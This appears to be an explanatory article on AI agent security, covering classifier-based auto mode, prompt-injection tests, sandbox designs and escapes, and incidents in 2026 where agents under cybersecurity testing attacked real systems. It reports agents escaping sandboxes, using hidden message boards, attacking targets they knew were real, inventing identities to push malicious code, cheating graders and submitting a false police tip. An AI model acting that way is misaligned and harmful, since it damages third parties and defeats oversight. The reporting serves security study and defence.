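The 83% figure is the most informative for everyday use because it comes from actions a Claude model actually attempted while helping someone. But with only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

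In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had authorised. For instance, a user might ask the agent to clean up a proposed change without giving it permission to overwrite the project's history. Invented attacks often don't involve this ambiguity, since hardly anyone would authorise sending passwords to a stranger, which may be why auto mode did better on them.

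Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier in Anthropic's auto mode by inserting attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a repository was public. Across all of Apollo's attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier also improved on attacks that Apollo had not shared with Anthropic. It caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

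Siren is a less independent test, because O'Rahilly and Kaviani report that they also used it to tune auto mode, so a high score on it is partly to be expected. Replaying an old record also can't show what the agent would have tried after being blocked.

That second question matters in the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Auto mode wasn't running at the time, so Anthropic applied it to the records of three incidents. It would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's and only 7% of an unreleased research model's. Anthropic concludes that auto mode would have stopped Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7. The research model's activity looked unusually like an ordinary hacking exercise, and auto mode's instructions are not to block such exercises.

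Anthropic also restarted some of the runs from the point where an action was blocked. Opus 4.7 generally gave up the attack on the real target, but Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again. Anthropic's confidence about Mythos 5 therefore depends partly on the user, who would see a prompt after three blocks in a row. This prompt is rarer and more alarming than a routine one, but it goes to people who approve nearly everything.

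The Mythos 5 incident supports hiding the agent's explanations from the classifier. A different Anthropic monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic removed that reasoning.

Data from ordinary use also favour auto mode. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged in May and June 2026, a model judge found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. These figures cover only flagged sessions, so they aren't rates of harm across all sessions. People may also choose different settings for different kinds of work, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment with the testers.

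### What wrong blocks cost

Auto mode could catch more harmful actions, but it would also block more ordinary ones. The quick filter alone missed 6.6% of the 52 overeager actions, but it also flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Claude Code at Anthropic. Adding the reasoning stage reduced the share of ordinary actions flagged to 0.4% but raised the share of overeager actions missed to 17%.

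Even a 0.4% false-positive rate can mean that most blocks are mistakes. If, hypothetically, one action in 10,000 were dangerous, auto mode would wrongly block about 40 harmless actions for each dangerous one it faced. If every block produced a prompt, the user would soon learn to dismiss the prompts, and approval fatigue would return. Sending the block back to the agent avoids this. The agent usually needs one extra attempt after a wrong block, though three wrong blocks in a row would still end an unattended job.

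Gusto, one of the companies using auto mode, reports a block in about 10% of sessions since mid-May. Anthropic presents this as a sign that auto mode is useful, but the figure doesn't show how many of the blocks were correct. Companies can reduce wrong blocks by telling the classifier which repositories and services they trust. Auto mode still doesn't suit some work. Anthropic doesn't use it in its own cybersecurity tests because it would block too much.

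For most users, the trade still saves time. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. With fewer interruptions, the user also has fewer chances to notice a problem that the classifier missed.

### Attacks on auto mode

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test auto mode against indirect prompt injection. Trajectory Labs used 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen, with ten attempts at each. Anthropic reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with auto mode on. For each model, that puts an upper limit of about 0.4% on the attack success rate if all attempts are independent, or about 4% on the share of similar scenarios that contain a weakness.

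The result shows very little about auto mode itself, because attacks on these models rarely succeeded even without it. With permission checks off and no additional safeguards, an average of 0.09% of attempts succeeded, which is two in 2,160 if that average covers the same three models.

The browser test in the Opus 5 system card is better evidence that auto mode adds protection. Without safeguards, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded in 29.7% of attempts and in 71 of the 129 scenarios. With auto mode on, none succeeded. According to Anthropic, the success rate per attempt for Opus 4.8 fell from 31.5% to 0.08%, or one success in 1,290 attempts. Auto mode includes probes as well as the classifier, so the test doesn't show how much each contributed.

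Trajectory Labs also ran its 72 scenarios on OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks succeeded in 19.03% of attempts in Codex's Full Access mode and 5.83% in Auto-review, its counterpart to auto mode. Auto-review reduced successful attacks by about 70%, but even then the agent was easier to hijack than Claude models running without checks.

The attacks had been tuned on Claude Opus 4.7, which if anything should have favoured the OpenAI model. But Anthropic paid for the test, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. Trajectory Labs also used its own browser connection for both products, so the test left out the protections in each company's browser extension.

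Later in August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that, even with auto mode on, hostile content could still make Claude Code run an attacker's code in about 80% of trials (Willison, 2026, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*). In a few cases, auto mode even prevented the agent from stopping the harmful code.

Rehberger's result is compatible with Trajectory Labs' zero successes in 720 attempts. Trajectory Labs used attacks developed against an older model, while Rehberger was looking for a way past auto mode and needed to find only one. The upper limits of 0.4% and 4% apply only to the attacks Trajectory Labs used, and Rehberger's 80% is the success rate of a single attack.

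Anthropic says that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk, and still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. Auto mode could make that review easier by giving users fewer routine prompts to attend to. But even early in a session, before they had seen many prompts, the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved about 83% of the dangerous commands.

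## What does isolating the agent prevent, and where has isolation failed?

*Isolation* limits what an agent can reach, whether an attacker, the user or the model is the source of the danger. Unlike an approval prompt or a classifier, it doesn't require a person or model to recognise a dangerous action in time.

Anthropic recommends limiting the agent's environment first, then using training and classifiers to influence what the agent does inside it. The credential theft in the February 2026 exercise was one of the incidents that led to this advice.

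Approving individual commands in advance, instead of isolating the agent, has its own problems. An agent from the data company Snowflake ran commands without asking if they were on a list of safe ones. PromptArmor found that planted text could use one of these commands to run an attacker's code, a flaw that has since been fixed. Willison (2026) distrusts all such lists. He would rather assume that a command can do anything its process has permission to do, and therefore restrict the process.

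An agent that can't reach anything outside its sandbox is useless, so every sandbox has openings. Many of the known failures happened at an opening someone left on purpose.

### Anthropic's three designs

When Claude writes and runs code in the claude.ai chat service, the code runs in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, and its files last only for that session. A compromised agent could ruin those files and presumably misuse any outside services the user had connected, but it couldn't reach the user's computer. Anthropic was mainly concerned with protecting its own servers and keeping customers apart, which is a familiar problem for cloud companies.

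Claude Code runs on the user's machine, where it needs access to real projects. Its sandbox uses isolation features of macOS and Linux. The agent can read files and change those in the project folder, but has no network access by default. Anthropic reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. That figure measures convenience and doesn't show how many harmful actions the sandbox prevented.

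Inside the sandbox, a compromised Claude Code could still wreck the project. It could also read private files elsewhere on the machine, so the network restriction has to stop it from sending them out. A process outside the sandbox decides, for each command, whether to enforce these limits. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive prompt injection or a careless approval can cause that process to run a command without the limits.

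Claude Cowork is for office workers, and Anthropic doesn't expect them to judge shell commands. Cowork's code therefore runs in a virtual machine that can access only a folder the user has chosen and Claude's own settings folder. The user's passwords and keys stay outside, and the virtual machine gets a token with limited rights that Anthropic can revoke separately. A compromised agent could damage the chosen folder unless the user has made it read-only. The user can also choose to let the agent edit files but not delete them. Connecting other services increases the damage a compromised agent could do.

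Cowork's whole agent originally ran inside the virtual machine, and nothing outside could grant it an exception. But Cowork couldn't work at all when the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent loop outside and left only code execution inside. It also moved locally installed connectors outside, partly because some of them need to work with other programs on the computer. Anthropic says that moving the loop had little effect on security, since the virtual machine still limits the code the agent runs. Moving the connectors weakens isolation more, because the virtual machine no longer restricts what they do.

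Damage can also outlast a session. If planted instructions end up in the agent's saved memory or settings, the agent loads them every time it starts. Anthropic expects this risk to grow as agents keep more information between sessions.

Isolating an agent in a virtual machine may limit the damage from an attack, but it may also make the damage slower to discover. Many companies install *endpoint detection and response* software, which looks for signs of an attack on each machine. This software treats Cowork's virtual machine as a single process and can't inspect what happens inside. Administrators can retrieve logs of the agent's activity afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

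Willison complains that vendors rarely document their sandboxes as thoroughly as Anthropic has, which makes it hard to say whether other companies' designs are better or worse.

### How data left through an approved domain

Cowork can't work entirely offline, so Anthropic gave it an *allowlist* of internet domains that the virtual machine may contact. All traffic passes through a *proxy*, a program that blocks any other destination. The list had to include the domain of Anthropic's API, the interface through which software uses Claude.

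An outsider reported to Anthropic that an attacker could steal a user's files despite the virtual machine and the proxy. A hostile file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The virtual machine worked as designed, but the proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on its list.

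Allowing a domain allows every function it offers, on anybody's account, but Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on where data could go. Cowork needed Anthropic's API to get replies from Claude, and the same API also stores files, so the allowlist let files be uploaded to anyone's Anthropic account.

The same problem can arise with any approved service where a stranger can have an account. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that permits email, where a hijacked agent can send private data out in a plausible message.

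Removing the domain from the list would have broken Cowork, so Anthropic added a proxy that also checks whose credentials a request carries. It accepts only the token issued to that virtual machine, so the attacker's key no longer works. It also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. The proxy runs inside the virtual machine because requests from Cowork look the same as any other customer's when they reach Anthropic's servers.

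This repair covers one domain, whose owner also makes the agent. Other services need their own rules, and checking the account may not be enough. CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, describes an agent that was allowed to use a gym's booking system, with no limit on whose reservations it could act on. A network filter can't easily enforce such a limit, because allowed and forbidden requests go to the same place.

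Some newer sandboxes keep the user's keys away from the agent. Willison describes a design in which the agent holds only a placeholder, and a proxy substitutes the real key when a request goes to an approved service. A hijacked agent can't steal the key, though it can still use the service. This design wouldn't have prevented the theft from Cowork, because the attacker supplied the key.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

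A sandbox limits what a hijacked agent can do, but it doesn't stop planted text from hijacking the agent. Another approach is to keep the model that chooses the actions from ever reading untrusted text.

The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. It builds on a two-model design that Willison proposed in 2023. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, describes how it works:

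1. A planning model receives the user's request, and nothing from outside. It writes a short program that sets out which tools to call and in what order.
2. An *interpreter*, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs information from an email or web page, a second model reads the text and returns an answer. This model has no tools.
4. The interpreter labels the answer with its source and with who may see it. It uses these labels to decide whether a later tool call may include the answer.

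The maintainer wanted a summary of twelve issues, one of which contained a line asking AI assistants to label it top priority. CaMeL's planning model would write a program that fetches the issues, asks the second model to summarise them, and shows the result. The program has no step that changes labels, so the planted line can't cause a label change. The second model might still describe the suggestion as urgent in its summary.

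*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) states that this two-model design guarantees that planted text can't add a tool call. The text can still make an answer wrong, and the program then uses the wrong answer. If the user asks the agent to send a report to the address in a document, an attacker who can edit the document can change the address. CaMeL's labels let the interpreter refuse to send private data to an address that came from an untrusted source.

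On AgentDojo's simulated tools, CaMeL stopped nearly all injections while completing a comparable share of tasks, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). But AgentDojo suits this design because its tools have clear names and predictable outputs, so a model can plan most tasks without seeing any results.

### CaMeL on a computer screen

Planning is much harder when the agent works through a screen, because it may find a cookie notice in the way or a browser already open, and the planning model can't see the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) extended CaMeL to computer use by having the planning model write a branch for each situation it expects might arise. A second model looks at the screen, reports which situation applies, and finds the buttons. The average program was 213 lines long, compared with 52 for AgentDojo, and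 about half of its steps were fallbacks that a given run never used.

Foerster and colleagues report that this agent keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance. They measured this on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could apparently do unprotected, and counted a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. With one attempt, the protected agent completed 28%. The unprotected agent was limited to 15 steps and completed 37.7% of the full benchmark instead of the published 58.1%, so isolation may reduce performance more than these results suggest.

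The guarantee is also weaker when the agent works through a screen. A click can do almost anything, depending on what is under the pointer, whereas an email tool always sends email. This makes CaMeL's rules about which data may go into which action hard to apply, and Foerster and colleagues left them out. They showed that a fake cookie notice in an advertisement could send the agent to an attacker's website. The attacker didn't need to add an action because the program already included a step for dismissing cookie notices. Two kinds of cross-check, including a second model's opinion, did not reliably stop such attacks.

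In October 2026, Seip and colleagues compared this agent with their own design, SA-CUA. SA-CUA's planning model does see the screen, but with everything an outsider could have written blacked out. If the model needs a hidden value, such as the name of a software package, the system uses trusted sources to work out what the value should be, then checks that the hidden value matches. An attacker can make this check fail, but can't use persuasive text to make it pass.

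The table shows the results with GPT-5.6 Luna as the planning model. The attack cases are 65 tasks adapted from RedTeamCUA, and the ordinary tasks contain no attacks.

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded | User's task completed despite attack | Ordinary desktop tasks completed | Ordinary web tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 38.5% | 98.5% | 58.3% | 91.9% |
| CaMeL for computer use | 0% | 27.7% | 8.3% | 19.2% |
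| SA-CUA | 0% | 81.5% | 38.9% | 49.5% |

CaMeL's 8.3% is a rough estimate, based on three tasks out of 36, and it comes from the makers of a competing design. But Foerster and colleagues' own result was also low. With a single attempt and a small model reading the screen, their agent completed 15% of 339 tasks from the same benchmark. CaMeL's perfect record against attacks may also be partly due to failing early, since many of its runs ended because it tried to click a link that wasn't clickable.

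SA-CUA gives up much less, but its guarantee depends on more assumptions. The user has to list trusted websites and contacts. Seip and colleagues also treat GitHub as a trusted reference because some tasks would otherwise be impossible, even though strangers can publish there. SA-CUA protects the agent from outside manipulation, but the agent could still put the user's confidential information in a public post. It used about four times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as the unprotected agent, even after reusing stored text to save money.

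Whether isolation is worth it depends partly on how well an ordinary agent resists attacks. Seip and colleagues tried ten of their hardest attacks on Claude Opus 5 with its normal safeguards, and it resisted all ten while completing every task. Claude Sonnet 5 fell for two, both times sending a sales report to someone impersonating a colleague. Many users will prefer an agent with Opus 5's record to an isolated one that fails half its ordinary web tasks. But a test of ten attacks can't rule out that as many as 26% of such attacks would succeed, and attackers can keep trying new ones.

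*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which applies CaMeL to teams of agents, predicts that isolation will reduce performance less as planning models improve. Foerster and colleagues also found that results depended mostly on the planning model. Better planning models should help with complicated tasks, but they won't help much when the user asks an agent to follow the instructions on a page, because no model can plan those steps without reading them. Seip and colleagues' system sends such requests back to the user for more detail.

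### Are sandboxes enough?

The case for sandboxes as the only firm boundary got stronger in August 2026, when Rehberger got past Claude Code's auto mode. He advised running unattended agents in a container or virtual machine, restricting their network access, monitoring them, and keeping credentials away from them. Willison agreed that this is the only safe way to run an agent that might attract an attacker. He later accepted a reader's point that the model had never followed a planted instruction. It had run ordinary-looking code in a folder where a hostile file changed what the code did. Even a model immune to prompt injection could have made that mistake, and a sandbox would have limited the damage.

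A boundary made of software can have flaws, however. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues used the UK AI Security Institute's benchmark of container escapes and found that models could identify and exploit flaws that the testers had added. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes the security company Trail of Bits' conclusion that an off-the-shelf virtual machine won't contain an agent skilled at hacking. At Anthropic, by contrast, the standard isolation software held, and the part that failed was a proxy the company had written itself. This doesn't contradict Trail of Bits' conclusion, because the software at Anthropic didn't have to contain an agent that was searching for flaws in virtual machines.

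An agent may not need to break its sandbox to get around it. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports ways around the sandboxes of Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent only had to write something that trusted software outside the sandbox later ran or treated as safe. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* includes the objection that these flaws are hard to exploit because the developer first has to trust a hostile project. The researchers reply that developers who use these agents face that risk every day. Claude Code wasn't among the four, but its sandbox also lets the agent write to a project folder that other programs use.

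In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026) assesses other people's arguments on this question from a cryptographer's viewpoint. The essay starts from that year's incidents, including one in which OpenAI's agents reached the open internet through the only network route the company had allowed them. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green describes agents in separate sandboxes that changed each other's behavior by leaving instructions in a shared store of software packages.

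Green argues that email, Slack and shared documents could connect people's personal agents in the same way. Hostile text could then spread from one agent to the next, like a computer worm. Green hadn't seen this happen outside tests by late September, but the possibility is a serious objection to isolating agents one at a time. Even if every sandbox worked perfectly, agents could still pass the attack along through channels they need for their jobs.

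Few people on either side think agents should run without a sandbox, but the two sides disagree about how much else is necessary. Sabin (2026), in *Forget the sandbox*, reports that security companies are looking for finer controls because agents can do harm with the access they already have. Perplexity researcher Zibi Braniecki told Sabin that the company is working on more precise permissions and separate AI systems to monitor agents. Precise permissions extend isolation by further limiting what an agent can access. AI monitors can miss harmful actions, as auto mode's classifier does.

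## What happened when agents under test reached real systems?

In some cybersecurity tests, the agent's task is to attack. In a *capture-the-flag* exercise, the agent has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. Developers use these exercises to find out what a model could do if misused, so they usually switch off the classifiers that stop customers from using it for hacking. The sandbox is then the main protection for everyone outside the test. Between 21 July and 5 August 2026, four organisations disclosed that agents in such tests had acted against real companies or people.

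### OpenAI's agents break out

On 16 July, the model-sharing site Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems, but Hugging Face didn't know which model was behind the attack. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own.

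OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a flaw in an assigned piece of software to obtain a flag. The sandbox had no direct internet access, but it was connected to an internal service for installing software packages. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to escape the sandbox and reach the internet. They then looked for ExploitGym's solutions at Hugging Face. An internal research model caused most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

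OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data, along with credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected, and *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found no sign of changes to its public models or datasets.

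Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. OpenAI's first alert came on 19 July, eight days after the agents got into Hugging Face's servers, but the company had missed earlier signs. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the package service as a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 4 July, the agents made so many requests that the service failed. OpenAI's security team rebuilt it, but the people leading the response didn't know about the message board. Testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board and a new route to the internet.

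The agents were trying to pass the test. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents had already obtained their flag by cheating. But they had read online that the grader also checked whether an agent had used the intended method, so they kept looking for the full solution. OpenAI's version of the grader had no such check, and the extra effort didn't raise their scores.

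At least one agent correctly reasoned that its task covered the exploit target, "not external HF", and paused. When another agent posted "GO" on the message board, the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. Other agents refused to take part, and one called what it saw on the board "clearly unethical".

### An open connection nobody knew about

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Anthropic began the search on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By the next day, it had found three incidents across six runs.

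All three happened in environments built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' cybersecurity abilities. Neither Irregular nor Anthropic knew that a misconfiguration had left the environments connected to the internet, so the agents could get online without breaking out. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, and the prompts set no limits on where they could look for the flag.

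The table also includes a fourth incident, which Anthropic disclosed on 9 September.

| Model | Runs | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Not yet studied in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Took credentials and user data from a company that shared a name with the fictional target, and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, but continued |
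| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's database | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into a company's online application | Eventually recognised that the target was real, and stopped |

In July, Anthropic considered the Opus 4.7 incident the most serious in its effects. Mythos 5's software was on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, for about an hour before PyPI removed it. Anthropic believes all 15 systems belonged to security companies, which install new packages to inspect them. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed the intrusions and might never have found out without the search.

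Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. The total includes every run in which internet access was possible, whether or not the model came across an outside system, so this rate doesn't measure how often Claude attacks a real system when it can.

### Two more disclosures in August

The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, describes a test in which agents were deliberately given internet access. The agents needed to download tools, and AISI wanted to measure what they could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. AISI hadn't told them to stay away from outside systems or real people, because it had not thought such instructions necessary for models with safety training.

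AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that only human vigilance prevented harm in several cases.

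The activity began on 25 July, and nobody was watching the test as it ran. On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

Nine runs out of 43 is 21%, but the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions in public, and later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a single sustained effort by one agent, so Mythos 5 probably starts this kind of activity on its own in fewer than 21% of runs.

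On 5 August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test, according to Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026). The test again came from Irregular, which told Reuters that this was the "exact same" environment problem that Anthropic had disclosed and that the model had not escaped a sandbox. The Information reported that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had altered the victim's internal systems.

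*Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Meta promised a full account once it had the facts. Two days after the disclosure, US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked Meta in a letter what instructions the model had received, when Meta had detected the breach and when it had told the victim. The letter describes all the companies' models as having worked to get online, which is true of OpenAI's, but in Irregular's environments the connection was already open. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that Irregular declined to say whether the same flaw had affected other clients.

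### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It had told the models they had no internet access, so they had some reason to treat everything they found as part of the exercise. The research model had also stopped when it realised its target was real.

Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real system, and continued. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing its software on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated. When security companies' scanners installed the software, Mythos 5 took the scanners for scripted actors in the exercise.

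Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, identifies two faults in the models as well as the security failure. The fuller assessment of 9 September calls them *biased reasoning* (interpreting evidence selectively to justify carrying on) and *recklessness* (pursuing the task even when it could cause harm). Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. After reading the records more thoroughly and replaying edited versions of them, it found that Mythos 5 mostly carried on even with stronger signs that the internet was real.

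The two faults don't always occur together. Opus 4.7 was right that the company was real, but assumed that attacking it was allowed because the name matched and the site was reachable. It almost never questioned that assumption. Mythos 5 showed both faults, which is why Anthropic is now more worried about its single run than about Opus 4.7's four runs, even though those four did more damage.

Anthropic still considers the misbehaviour narrow. Each model worked alone on the task it had been given and did not try to hide what it had done. Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the origin of its biased reasoning and found no single cause.

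The fourth incident happened in January 2026 but went unnoticed until August, when Anthropic staff were gathering material for an outside investigation and found a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. These transcripts came from runs with internet access. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including those from other evaluations and training runs. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents, in seven runs, and nothing else as severe.

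The wider search found all four incidents that Anthropic already knew about, including the one the first search had missed. That is reassuring, but four known cases are a weak test of a search. A search that detected only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

### A false police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes milder cases. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the break-ins.

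The best-known case involved the Philadelphia police. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on an assignment to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was a police site about unsolved murders, and Haiku filled in the site's form, indicating that it might have information about a case. Separately, a Claude model submitted forms to another government website when it should have stopped before submitting them.

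Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

Nobody had asked Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, to attack anything. So an agent can affect strangers during a test without advanced hacking skills or an offensive task. Whoever designed the assignment is also partly to blame, because an agent that has to invent and complete tasks on live web pages will eventually reach a form, and the obvious last step is to submit it. The same mistake would have been harmless on a copy of the website.

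A reviewer searching for break-ins could easily overlook a case like this, because agents routinely submit forms for legitimate reasons. To recognise the mistake, the reviewer has to know that the information was invented and that the police would receive it.

### New rules for testers

Anthropic and OpenAI both monitored many of their internal coding agents, but had the same gap in monitoring evaluations. OpenAI's reasoning monitors didn't run on the evaluations in its incident, and Anthropic generally checked only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, told Osmonbekov she was surprised the companies hadn't monitored the models in real time.

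After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It then built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. By 31 August, both internal and outside cybersecurity evaluations were running again.

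Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of practices:

- The test runs in a hardened sandbox without internet access by default, and the tester verifies this before every evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester first work out whether they can reliably detect and stop an agent that goes out of bounds.
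- Before the evaluation, the tester has the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and try to escape, under close supervision, and report any success.
- The tester confirms that each challenge has a solution. An agent that can't complete a task the intended way often looks for another.
- Every prompt states which targets and actions are allowed, and where the network boundary is.
- A monitor that knows these limits watches the run and ends it if the agent crosses them.

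The prompt also has to phrase its limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which is still clear if somebody has left the connection open. The statement "You do not have internet access" was false in all four of Anthropic's incidents, and an agent that believes it may conclude that any website it can reach must be fake.

AISI made similar changes. It used to grant internet access by default in this kind of test, but staff now have to justify it each time. AISI is also adding finer network controls, live monitoring and checks that each task is solvable.

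OpenAI paused training on its latest models intended for release, and at the end of August its largest planned training run was still on hold. It now monitors the reasoning of all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they are trained or evaluated with tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both slowed some work but that "neither is stopping".

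In October, the milder cases led Anthropic to suspend live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This restriction is broader than the August rules, which covered cybersecurity tests and wouldn't have applied to Haiku's assignment.

### Outside investigations

Most of these accounts come from the organisations whose tests went wrong. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and the AI safety group Redwood Research jointly investigated OpenAI's incident and published their own report on 26 August.

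METR also agreed to investigate all four Claude incidents. Anthropic says the agreement gives METR wide access to transcripts and lets employees share confidential information. The initial term was eight weeks and could be extended, but METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October, is based only on the August version of that report and doesn't investigate the incidents.

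AISI published a further investigation of its own incident on 23 October, alongside Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). METR has also searched its own evaluations, and reported in a 31 August update that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders (METR, 2026).

### Did the testers fail, or the models?

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* blames Anthropic's incidents on the set-up, which gave the models false information that they believed. A lot of evidence supports this. Anthropic thinks none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as planned. One company's misconfiguration affected models from two developers, which suggests that the fault wasn't specific to Claude. The agents had also been told to attack something, with no stated limits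 and without the usual safeguards, such as auto mode.

This explanation fits the other cases much less well. OpenAI's agents started in a closed sandbox and opened it themselves. AISI's agents had internet access by design, so they had no reason to assume every site they reached was fake. Some of them had a faulty prompt that made the task look impossible within the rules, but others overstepped even though they had the instructions they needed to solve it. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way nobody wanted.

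Agents also behaved differently under the same conditions. Some of OpenAI's agents left the message board while others took part. In AISI's test, five models never exceeded their bounds. The AISI comparison is weaker evidence, since a less capable model may stay within bounds only because it can't find a way to exceed them.

The testers' mistakes gave most of these agents access to real systems and delayed the discovery of what they did there. But that access doesn't explain why agents invented false identities or kept attacking a company they knew was real. Both the testing mistakes and the agents' behavior need fixing, since even a careful tester can miss something. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox before the incident, and the agents still got out through previously unknown flaws.

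## Do agents behave differently when they think they are being tested?

Some do, and their test results can then be misleading in either direction. For example, an agent that is moving an app to a new server may find a colleague's password. If it suspects that testers planted the password, it may leave it alone, even though it would have used a real one. The test then makes the agent look safer than it is. But the agent may also decide that the office, the colleague and the account are all fake, and log in because it thinks nobody can get hurt. This may make the agent look worse than it would be in real use if the office is simulated, but if the office is real, the agent can do real damage.

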